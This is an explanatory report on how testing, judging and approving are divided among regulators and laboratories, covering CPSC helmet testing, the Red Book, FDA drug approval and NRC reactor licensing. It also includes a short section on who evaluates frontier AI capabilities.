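# Who Tests and Who Approves: Safety Agencies, Testing Laboratories and AI Capability Decisions

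## What separate jobs go into a safety decision?

Governments regulate products to try to keep them from harming people, but how they do so varies a good deal by product. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and nobody may run a power reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A carmaker can sell cars without prior approval by declaring that they meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them afterwards. Other bodies, such as the World Health Organization's cancer agency, study dangers and publish findings but cannot forbid anything. Governments now have to choose among these arrangements for the most capable artificial intelligence models.

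A safety decision can involve five separate jobs. People often sort regimes by whether the body that tests a product also approves it, but that question combines several of these jobs. The first is setting the threshold, the line that changes what people may do with a product once the product crosses it. The second, often done by a different party, is producing evidence by running tests or gathering studies. The third is judging from that evidence which side of the line the product is on. The fourth is authorizing, in which an authority grants or refuses permission where the law requires it. The last is enforcement, which covers inspections, fines and orders to take goods off the market. One body can do all five jobs, but in most regimes several bodies share them.

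### A bicycle helmet, from rule to recall

A child's bicycle helmet shows how the jobs in a safety decision can be divided among different bodies. Congress and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency for household and recreational goods, set the threshold. Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act in 1994, and in 1998 the agency issued a binding rule under it, the *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets*. The agency drew many of the requirements from existing voluntary standards and added others, including some specific to children's helmets. The best-known requirement limits the peak acceleration of the head inside the helmet to 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity, when the helmet hits a hard surface in the test.

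CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* explains how a laboratory produces the evidence. The laboratory needs at least eight helmets of each size of a model. It keeps two at room conditions, chills two to around −15 °C, heats two to around 50 °C and holds two under water, each for 4 to 24 hours. Technicians then fit each helmet on a dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drop it down a guide onto an anvil. The helmet hits a flat anvil at about 6.2 meters per second, after a fall of about two meters, and a rounded or curb-shaped anvil at about 4.8 meters per second. Four of the helmets take four impacts each and the other four take one each, for a total of twenty.

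Each peak reading is a measurement, a test result with a stated method and uncertainty. Turning readings into a pass or a fail requires a decision rule. For helmets, a single reading above 300 g on any sample fails the model, so under the guidance 299 g passes and 301 g fails.

Who runs a helmet's drop tests depends on the rider's age. For an adult helmet, the maker or importer must have "a reasonable testing program", and an importer may rely on the foreign factory's tests if it checks the records. Federal law is stricter for children's products, which must be tested by an outside laboratory that CPSC has accepted. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, there are more than 600 such laboratories worldwide. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* includes bicycle helmets.

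The outside laboratory reports its results to the manufacturer, importer or private labeler, which then writes and signs a Children's Product Certificate stating that the helmet complies. CPSC's *FAQs* on certification state that the laboratory does not issue this certificate. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) traces this division of work to the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires both a third-party test and a company certificate based on it. The company selling the helmet therefore makes the formal judgment that it complies, but needs the outside laboratory's evidence to do so.

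The helmet can go on sale once it has passed the test and the certificate is signed, without anyone authorizing it. Since July 8, 2026, importers of most regulated consumer goods have had to file their certificates electronically with US customs. The government therefore learns about the goods at the border, but the filing is a declaration, not an application for approval.

The CPSC enforces its safety rules mostly after products are sold. Selling a product that breaks one of these rules is illegal, but the agency must generally hold an administrative hearing before it can order a recall, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. The agency therefore usually tries to negotiate a voluntary recall, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. CPSC's *R.X.Y Bicycle Helmets Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026) describes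 a seller's January 2026 recall of about 170 adult helmets, which were sold on Amazon for about $23 from September through November 2025. A larger recall, dated November 19, 2026, covers 16,730 youth helmets. CPSC's *Cipton Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* reports that they did not meet requirements for impact protection, staying in place during a fall and certification. Without prior approval, some bad helmets will reach buyers, and recalls cover only those that someone has identified.

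### The vocabulary of testing and approving

Laws and agencies use words such as "certify" and "approve" loosely, so a common vocabulary helps. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), provides one and divides the path from test to certificate into steps. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Review considers whether the testing was adequate and what the results imply about whether the object meets the requirements. A decision is the conclusion that the object has or has not been shown to meet them, and attestation means issuing a statement based on that decision.

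The name of the statement depends on who makes it. The first party is the provider of the product, the second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A first-party statement is a declaration, which most people call self-certification. Certification, in the strict sense, is a third party's written statement that a product meets a standard. By these definitions, the Children's Product Certificate is misnamed, because the company that sells the helmet issues it. ISO/IEC also count an external consultant's work as first-party activity if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

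Accreditation is a third party's finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work. It applies to the tester, not the product. A laboratory accredited to test cribs may not be accredited to test helmets, so CPSC's public list of accepted laboratories gives a scope for each one.

ISO/IEC use "determination" for fact-finding, the stage at which testing and inspection happen. Regulators and lawyers usually use it for a named body's finding that a product has or has not crossed a threshold, which is closer to what ISO/IEC call a decision. The regulators' sense is more useful for asking who decides, because it separates the finding from the measurements it is based on.

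Authorization, such as a license or approval, is a further legal step that allows a company to sell, build or use a product. A certificate does not give this permission on its own. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself, so any legal force a certificate has must come from a law or contract that calls for it.

### Hazard, risk and the Red Book

A suspected carcinogen is harder to judge than a helmet. A laboratory can drop a helmet and measure the impact, but nobody can expose people to a suspected carcinogen and wait thirty years for the results. Specialists in such substances distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, the likelihood and severity of harm under real exposure. A drum of benzene is always a hazard, but it poses little risk in a sealed warehouse and a great deal if it leaks into a well.

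The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, set out the standard version of a related distinction, between risk assessment and risk management. Congress had ordered the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, to find out whether the scientists who assess risks should work apart from the officials who regulate those risks.

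The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification determines whether a substance can cause a given illness. Dose-response assessment estimates how the chance of illness changes with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter. Risk characterization combines those estimates into an expected amount of illness, along with the uncertainties. Risk management then uses that result to choose a response, taking engineering, cost and politics into account.

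Yet the committee did not regard assessment as pure science, and it illustrated this with an example from toxicology. Regulators were often concerned with cancer risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumor incidence by 1 percent. To estimate lower risks, analysts had to extrapolate from the animal data with a mathematical model. Several models fitted the data about equally well, but their estimates differed, sometimes widely, at the low doses that concerned regulators. Biological evidence ruled out some models, but choosing among the rest involved deciding how cautious to be. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader policy choices of risk management.

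This is the main reason the committee advised against moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies. It wanted agencies to keep the two activities clearly distinct, put their assessments and assumptions in writing, follow common guidelines for drawing inferences, and obtain independent scientific review. It argued that a separate organization would "simply move risk assessment policy into a different organization", which would then need its own political accountability. The committee also expected delays and poorer communication between assessors and regulators, and reported seeing both where the two worked in different organizations. It also worried that agencies would lose their scientific competence, but had not observed this.

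The National Research Council still accepted that separation may help keep regulatory preferences out of the science. Its evidence was thin because the agencies differed too much to compare cleanly, data were scarce, and the committee's members relied heavily on their own experience. The committee found no structure that clearly produced better assessments, but it did not find that separation fails. It said that it could not determine the best degree of separation for any particular agency.

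Agencies already used arrangements in between. Under a 1981 law, the CPSC had to consult a panel of seven outside scientists before making rules on a product that might cause cancer, birth defects or mutations. The panel would report on the hazard and, if feasible, estimate the harm. The agency had to consider the report but, as the committee read the law, did not have to follow it. In another case, scientists assembled a single assessment of formaldehyde for several agencies, which then did not regulate in the same way. The committee found this acceptable because agencies with different legal duties can reasonably act differently on the same estimate of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that it has since built the Red Book's principles into its practice.

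### Who does which job

Drug companies run or pay for most of the trials behind an FDA approval, and a company that wants a reactor license submits its own safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agencies' staff review this work, question it and sometimes run checks of their own. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, but besides testing them, it writes the safety standards and can compel a recall. The usual contrast between agencies that test and approve, such as the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and bodies that only test is therefore wrong about both groups.

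The same exercise can be done for bodies with quite different powers: the European Union's medicines and food agencies; the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC); the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods; and UL, a private American testing and certification organization.

| Regime | Sets the threshold | Produces the evidence | Judges it | Authorizes | Enforces |
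|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (drugs) | Congress and the FDA | Mostly the applicant | FDA | FDA | FDA, with the courts |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress and the Commission | Mostly the applicant | Commission and its staff | Commission | Commission |
| EU drug and food bodies | EU law | Mostly the applicant | The scientific agencies, in opinions | Usually the European Commission | Mostly national authorities |
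| IARC | IARC, for its own hazard categories | Researchers elsewhere, in published studies | IARC's expert working groups | Nobody | Nobody |
| NIST | Usually others; NIST publishes methods and voluntary standards | NIST and laboratories that use its methods | Usually whoever uses the measurement | Nobody | Nobody |
| NHTSA (cars) | Congress and NHTSA | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests some cars later | The manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | Nobody | NHTSA |
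| UL | UL's standards committees, among others | Mostly UL's laboratories | UL | Nobody at UL; codes or buyers may demand its mark | UL, over its own mark; public inspectors, over codes |

The table shows that the authorities that can refuse permission run few of the tests. NIST and UL do a great deal of measuring, but they cannot grant or refuse the legal right to sell. A company that needs approval normally has to supply the evidence itself, and the authority's power comes from being able to reject that evidence as insufficient.

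Frontier AI has no settled division of these jobs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or weapons biology. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act, for instance by tightening security or withholding the model. Developers have often done most of the jobs themselves, from writing the threshold and running the tests to judging the results and choosing whether to release the model. Government testers in the United States and Britain now examine some models as well. A test score alone doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the score depends partly on how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's abilities, and because somebody must choose how much doubt to tolerate.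 A developer with a product to sell may resolve that doubt differently from a public laboratory, or from a regulator that will be blamed if the model does harm.

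## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

A drug company produces most of the evidence on its own product, but by the time it applies for approval, it has usually spent years discussing with the FDA which tests to run.

### Human trials

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the compound to people, it must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the animal results, a description of how it makes the compound and a plan for the first trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it does not, the trial may begin once an ethics board approves it. Reviewers who see an unreasonable risk to volunteers, either before or during a trial, can impose a clinical hold, which stops the company from dosing anyone until it has dealt with the problem.

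In June 2026 the agency proposed a faster version of this step. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) outlines a pilot program in which companies would prepare their INDs with academic medical centers or contract research firms and submit them in parts. The agency hopes this will reduce the need for holds. It also noted that some companies send more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and estimated that sending only what is required could save them 6 to 12 months.

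Trials usually come in three phases. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 80 people to find out how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The trials a company relies on for approval are called pivotal trials. One pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million, according to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), which Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary wrote while Prasad ran the FDA's center for biological products and Makary was the agency's commissioner.

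Before these trials start, FDA staff advise companies on whom to enroll, what to compare the drug with and which outcome to measure. A company can ignore the advice, but it risks spending years on a trial that the agency will reject. The FDA can therefore block a product without ever receiving an application, as it nearly did with uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, Makary and Prasad insisted on a new trial, in which some patients would undergo sham surgery, before the agency would consider an application. After both men left in spring 2026, their successors decided that the company's existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied in September.

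### The application and the review

The company applies for approval with a new drug application, or with a biologics license application for products such as vaccines and antibodies. It normally pays a user fee that helps fund the review. The FDA first checks whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it. AJMC, a health care news outlet, reported that the agency refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, then agreed in February 2026 to review it.

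A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other specialists then examines the application. Because the company submits data on individual patients, the agency's statisticians can rerun the company's analyses and check whether the results hold under different assumptions. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the trial sites.

For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote. In summer 2026, one committee voted 9–3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It then voted 10–3 in favor of RP1, a melanoma treatment, although FDA reviewers had called the main trial "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* reports that the agency then missed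 its deadline for deciding on RP1. Karim Mikhail, who now heads the biologics center, argues in BioSpace's *FDA's new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices* that these meetings come too late for patients to have much influence, because the trials are already set. He says patients should help choose the outcomes that trials measure from the start.

The FDA ends its review with one of two letters. An approval letter lets the company market the drug for the uses on its label, though doctors may prescribe it for others. A complete response letter lists the problems that prevent approval, and the company can fix them and apply again. The FDA long kept complete response letters confidential, so the public usually learned of a rejection from the company. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that companies' press releases can have "a not-exact relationship" with the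 letters. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025, but BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* explains that FDA regulations treat the existence of an unannounced application as confidential. The agency has since asked for explicit legal authority to publish the letters.

The FDA can still demand label changes, order further studies or withdraw an approval once a drug is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the agency's power drops sharply at that point, because control over market entry gives companies the strongest reason to comply.

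### Where the FDA tests for itself

The FDA does not normally run its own trials to find out whether a new drug works, but it does test products for quality. The clearest example is lot release, which applies to most vaccines. Even after a vaccine is approved, the manufacturer must send the agency its test results for each lot, along with samples if asked, and wait for the agency to release the lot before shipping it. The FDA tests samples from some lots in its own laboratories and relies on the manufacturer's results for others.

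FDA laboratories also examine drugs already on sale. In 2018 manufacturers recalled batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, that contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. FDA chemists developed methods to measure NDMA, tested products from several companies and published the results. The agency then used the measurements, along with assumptions about exposure, to estimate that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the contaminated batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer.

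### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1938, after a toxic liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Companies did not have to show that their drugs worked, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The drug was already popular in West Germany and many other countries, where doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, found the safety evidence inadequate. She repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, and asked for data on nerve damage and on use in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns. Thalidomide harmed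 more than 10,000 children worldwide.

The FDA never approved Merrell's application, but the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called investigational use. About 20,000 patients took them, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. At the time, a company did not need the agency's permission to give doctors an experimental drug.

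Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These gave the FDA authority over human trials, required researchers to obtain patients' consent in most cases, and ended automatic approval. They also required companies to prove that a drug was effective, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating high drug prices and misleading claims, and the scandal revived his stalled bill. The effectiveness requirement also covered drugs approved since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed more than 3,400 of these products and found over 1,000 ineffective for their claimed uses.

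### How much evidence is "substantial"?

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must be good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims. FDA regulations add that a trial must separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Randomization, a control group and keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received the drug help to do this. Neither the law nor the regulations set a numerical score that a drug must reach.

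Because Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural, the FDA generally asked for two successful trials. The second trial also guarded against chance results. Under the usual decision rule, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing a benefit in one trial, which Prasad and Makary express as 250 in 10,000. The chance of this happening in both trials is about 6 in 10,000.

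The number of useless drugs that pass also depends on the number that companies test. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | about 23 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | fewer than 1 | 0.7% |
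| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | about 13 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | fewer than 1 | under 0.1% |

In this example, a second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects more of the drugs that work. A second trial matters most when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. The calculation assumes that the trials' errors are independent, which is optimistic if both trials share a design flaw.

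Congress amended the law in 1997 to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as data from a related disease or from similar drugs. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the studies behind approvals from 2016 through 2024 and found that the most common number per drug fell to one from 2017 onward. The number of studies is a rough guide to their quality, since one large trial can be more informative than two small ones.

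Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the FDA's default. They argued that biological knowledge now provides much of the confidence that once came from a second trial, and that a second trial adds little if it has a poor control group or a badly chosen outcome. The agency could still require two trials, for example if a drug's mechanism was unclear. The change matters most for common diseases, as AJMC noted, because many drugs for cancer and rare diseases already needed only one.

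Some objections were legal. Experts told STAT it was unclear whether the agency could abandon the two-trial standard altogether (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Other critics, including former senior FDA officials interviewed in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), objected to announcing the policy in a journal. In July, Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that two other articles by the same authors were not statements of FDA policy. His letter did not address the one-trial article, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

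The FDA's June draft policy, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes two ways to rely on a single trial. A company can pair an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from other well-controlled trials, or pair a "highly persuasive" trial with weaker evidence from early studies. The draft also allows the statistical threshold to change. For example, the usual 2.5 percent may be too lenient for a drug with little scientific support.

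Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats the single trial as the new default, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* notes that the FDA did not explicitly adopt a default. The second reading is closer to the text, which has the FDA still decide case by case. The draft does not bind the FDA, and the agency's leadership keeps changing. Diamantas resigned effective December 4, and Sara Brenner will replace him, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

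### Benefit against risk

To approve a drug, the FDA must find that it is safe as well as effective. Since every drug has side effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label. According to the agency's June draft, a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. The FDA also has to judge whether the benefit matters to patients, because a large trial can reliably detect an improvement too small for anyone to notice. Even a small reduction in deaths, however, may justify approval.

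Thalidomide shows why the intended use matters. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It can cause birth defects, so it is distributed under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. That risk made it unacceptable as a treatment for nausea, but doctors can manage the risk in patients with few good alternatives.

### Aducanumab

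In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of its outside experts. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identically designed phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors scored their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, where higher scores mean worse dementia.

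Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analyzed a larger set of data and found that the two trials gave different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a 22 percent slower decline. In ENGAGE, they worsened by 0.03 points more. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of patients on the high dose, most of whom had no symptoms.

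Biogen argued that ENGAGE failed because fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. This explanation was plausible, but the company arrived at it after seeing the results. The FDA's clinical review supported approval, while its statistical reviewer found the evidence inadequate. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee whether, given the other evidence, EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

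The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021, through accelerated approval. The agency created this route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, so that it could approve drugs for serious diseases using a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as a blood count or tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For aducanumab, the FDA used the reduction in amyloid, which both trials had clearly shown, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited. Few disputed the measurement, but critics doubted that removing amyloid would help patients. The committee had not voted on whether to approve the drug on that basis, and three of its members resigned after the decision.

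In December 2022, after an 18-month investigation, two House committees reported that the FDA and Biogen had worked unusually closely, with at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in about a year, and had written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. Early consultation can improve trials, but here the reviewers helped prepare the case they were supposed to judge.

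Few patients took the drug. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, restricted coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, calling this a business decision unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed decline in trials and won full approval. Their results lend some support to the FDA's reliance on amyloid, but they cannot show whether aducanumab helped anyone.

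### The two errors

The FDA can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. Economists such as Milton Friedman have long argued that officials fear the first error far more. Journalists can interview the victims of a harmful drug, and Congress can hold hearings about them, but patients who die waiting for a good drug may never know it existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

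In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the drawbacks of this caution. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and argued that the drugs that did appear were no better on average. Critics replied that the law could not have caused the whole decline, because it had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless.

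Another reply is that patients waiting for a drug can be very visible. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and that month the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. Alzheimer's groups campaigned for aducanumab, and the mother of a boy taking deramiocel pleaded with the committee to recommend it. Officials facing this pressure may fear rejecting a drug more than approving a bad one. Friedman's argument is therefore more convincing for illnesses whose patients are not organized, or for drugs so early in development that nobody knows whom they would help.

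Other critics think the FDA already approves too much. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law, told STAT that even before the 2026 announcement, the agency had faced criticism for relying on single trials too often. An agency can be too lenient with some drugs and too strict with others, and Prasad, who made that announcement, has complained about both. In his blog post *Calley Means on Rogan/ CBS*, he wrote that the FDA approves some products that almost surely do not work, partly because of lobbying, and that needless regulatory hurdles can also hold back progress.

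The AI Now Institute credits the FDA's demand for evidence before approval with pushing companies to do research they would otherwise have skipped. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish a trial that might go badly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

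In 2019 the economists Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA should be to minimize the combined harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, they concluded that the agency should accept a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving a useless drug, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they put the best figure at 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than current practice. These figures depend on how the economists weighed deaths and disability against side effects, and patients with the same disease may weigh them differently.

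## How does a nuclear regulator license a reactor?

Like the FDA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies mainly on evidence from the applicant. A company can't study severe accidents by causing them in hundreds of reactors, so most of the evidence about such accidents comes from calculations, backed by tests of fuel, pumps and other parts.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

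According to the NRC's *Our History*, a 1954 law made the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. A dispute over emergency cooling showed how those responsibilities could conflict.

By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, the heavy shell meant to keep radioactive material inside. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real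 systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then announced interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. It had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, a new type it was eager to develop. The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation concludes that this conduct lent support to critics who thought the AEC neglected safety to promote the industry it regulated.

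Supporters of nuclear power wanted a split too. After the 1973–1974 oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, the law gave regulation to the NRC and development to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The AEC's safety staff had worked under commissioners who also wanted reactors built, whereas the NRC made the final decisions on safety.

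### From application to operation

Under the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and later an operating license to run it. It can instead apply for a combined license that covers both, often for a design that the NRC has already certified.

The main part of the application is a safety analysis report. In it, the company describes the site and the design, and calculates what would happen in design-basis accidents, which are the accidents the plant must withstand. For a conventional water-cooled reactor, one of these is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The company must show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), even if a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time. The AEC set that limit after 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling.

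NRC engineers divide the report by subject, send the company written questions and examine the calculations behind its claims. They sometimes repeat an analysis with the agency's own computer models, especially if a result is close to a limit or the design is unusual. They also have to judge whether the company's experiments resemble the real reactor closely enough to support its models. The staff then write a safety evaluation report, which explains what they accept and why, and lists any conditions they would attach. Other staff review the environmental effects.

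The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established by law in 1957, has traditionally reviewed the staff's work on major applications and sent the Commission its written opinion. Like the FDA's committees, it only advises, but it has influenced policy. It was the first to warn that a melted core could breach containment, and its pressure led the AEC to set up a task force on the problem in 1966.

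People with a direct stake, such as neighbors of the site, can ask for a hearing. They must raise a contention, a specific claim that the application is wrong or incomplete. A licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to hear and rules on them. The losing side can appeal to the Commission, which has up to five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Atomic Energy Act has also long required a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects. In that hearing, the Commission itself examines whether the staff's review was good enough.

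In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant with four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes it as the first US permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The NRC's staff had issued their environmental assessment in May and completed their safety evaluation in October. The company still needs an operating license before it can load fuel (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*). The NRC can therefore let construction begin while some design details are unfinished, but the company will have spent a lot of money on the plant by the time the NRC decides on the operating license.

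Once a plant is running, the NRC typically keeps two resident inspectors there, and specialists visit to check particular systems. The agency can fine the owner or order the reactor to shut down. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Nilsen also reported an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, though officials said this would not affect the resident inspectors.

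### What counts as safe enough?

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress never defined the phrase. The NRC generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the agency's regulations, but can demand more if it finds a danger the regulations do not cover. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. It also held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may do so when requiring safety beyond that level.

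In 1986 the Commission published safety goals that put numbers on acceptable risk. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1 percent of their risk from other causes.

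To check a plant against these goals, analysts must estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how quickly people would leave. The NRC therefore also uses a simpler standard, endorsed by the Commission in 1990, that severe core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so at that rate a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one such accident per century. Accidents this rare cannot be counted to confirm the figure for a new design.

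### A two-step event tree

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of core damage. They start with something that could go wrong, such as a storm that cuts off outside electricity, and list the safety systems that would have to respond. Each system either works or fails, and the branching paths form an event tree. Diagrams called fault trees break each system's failure into smaller causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake.

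Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its diesel generators fail to start 1 percent of the time. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until power returns, but the pump fails 5 percent of the time.

| Path after losing outside power | Calculation | Times per year | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | No |
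| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.000475 | No |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.000025 | Yes |

This path leads to core damage about once in 40,000 years, which is well below a rate of once in 10,000 years. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such paths, including those that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes.

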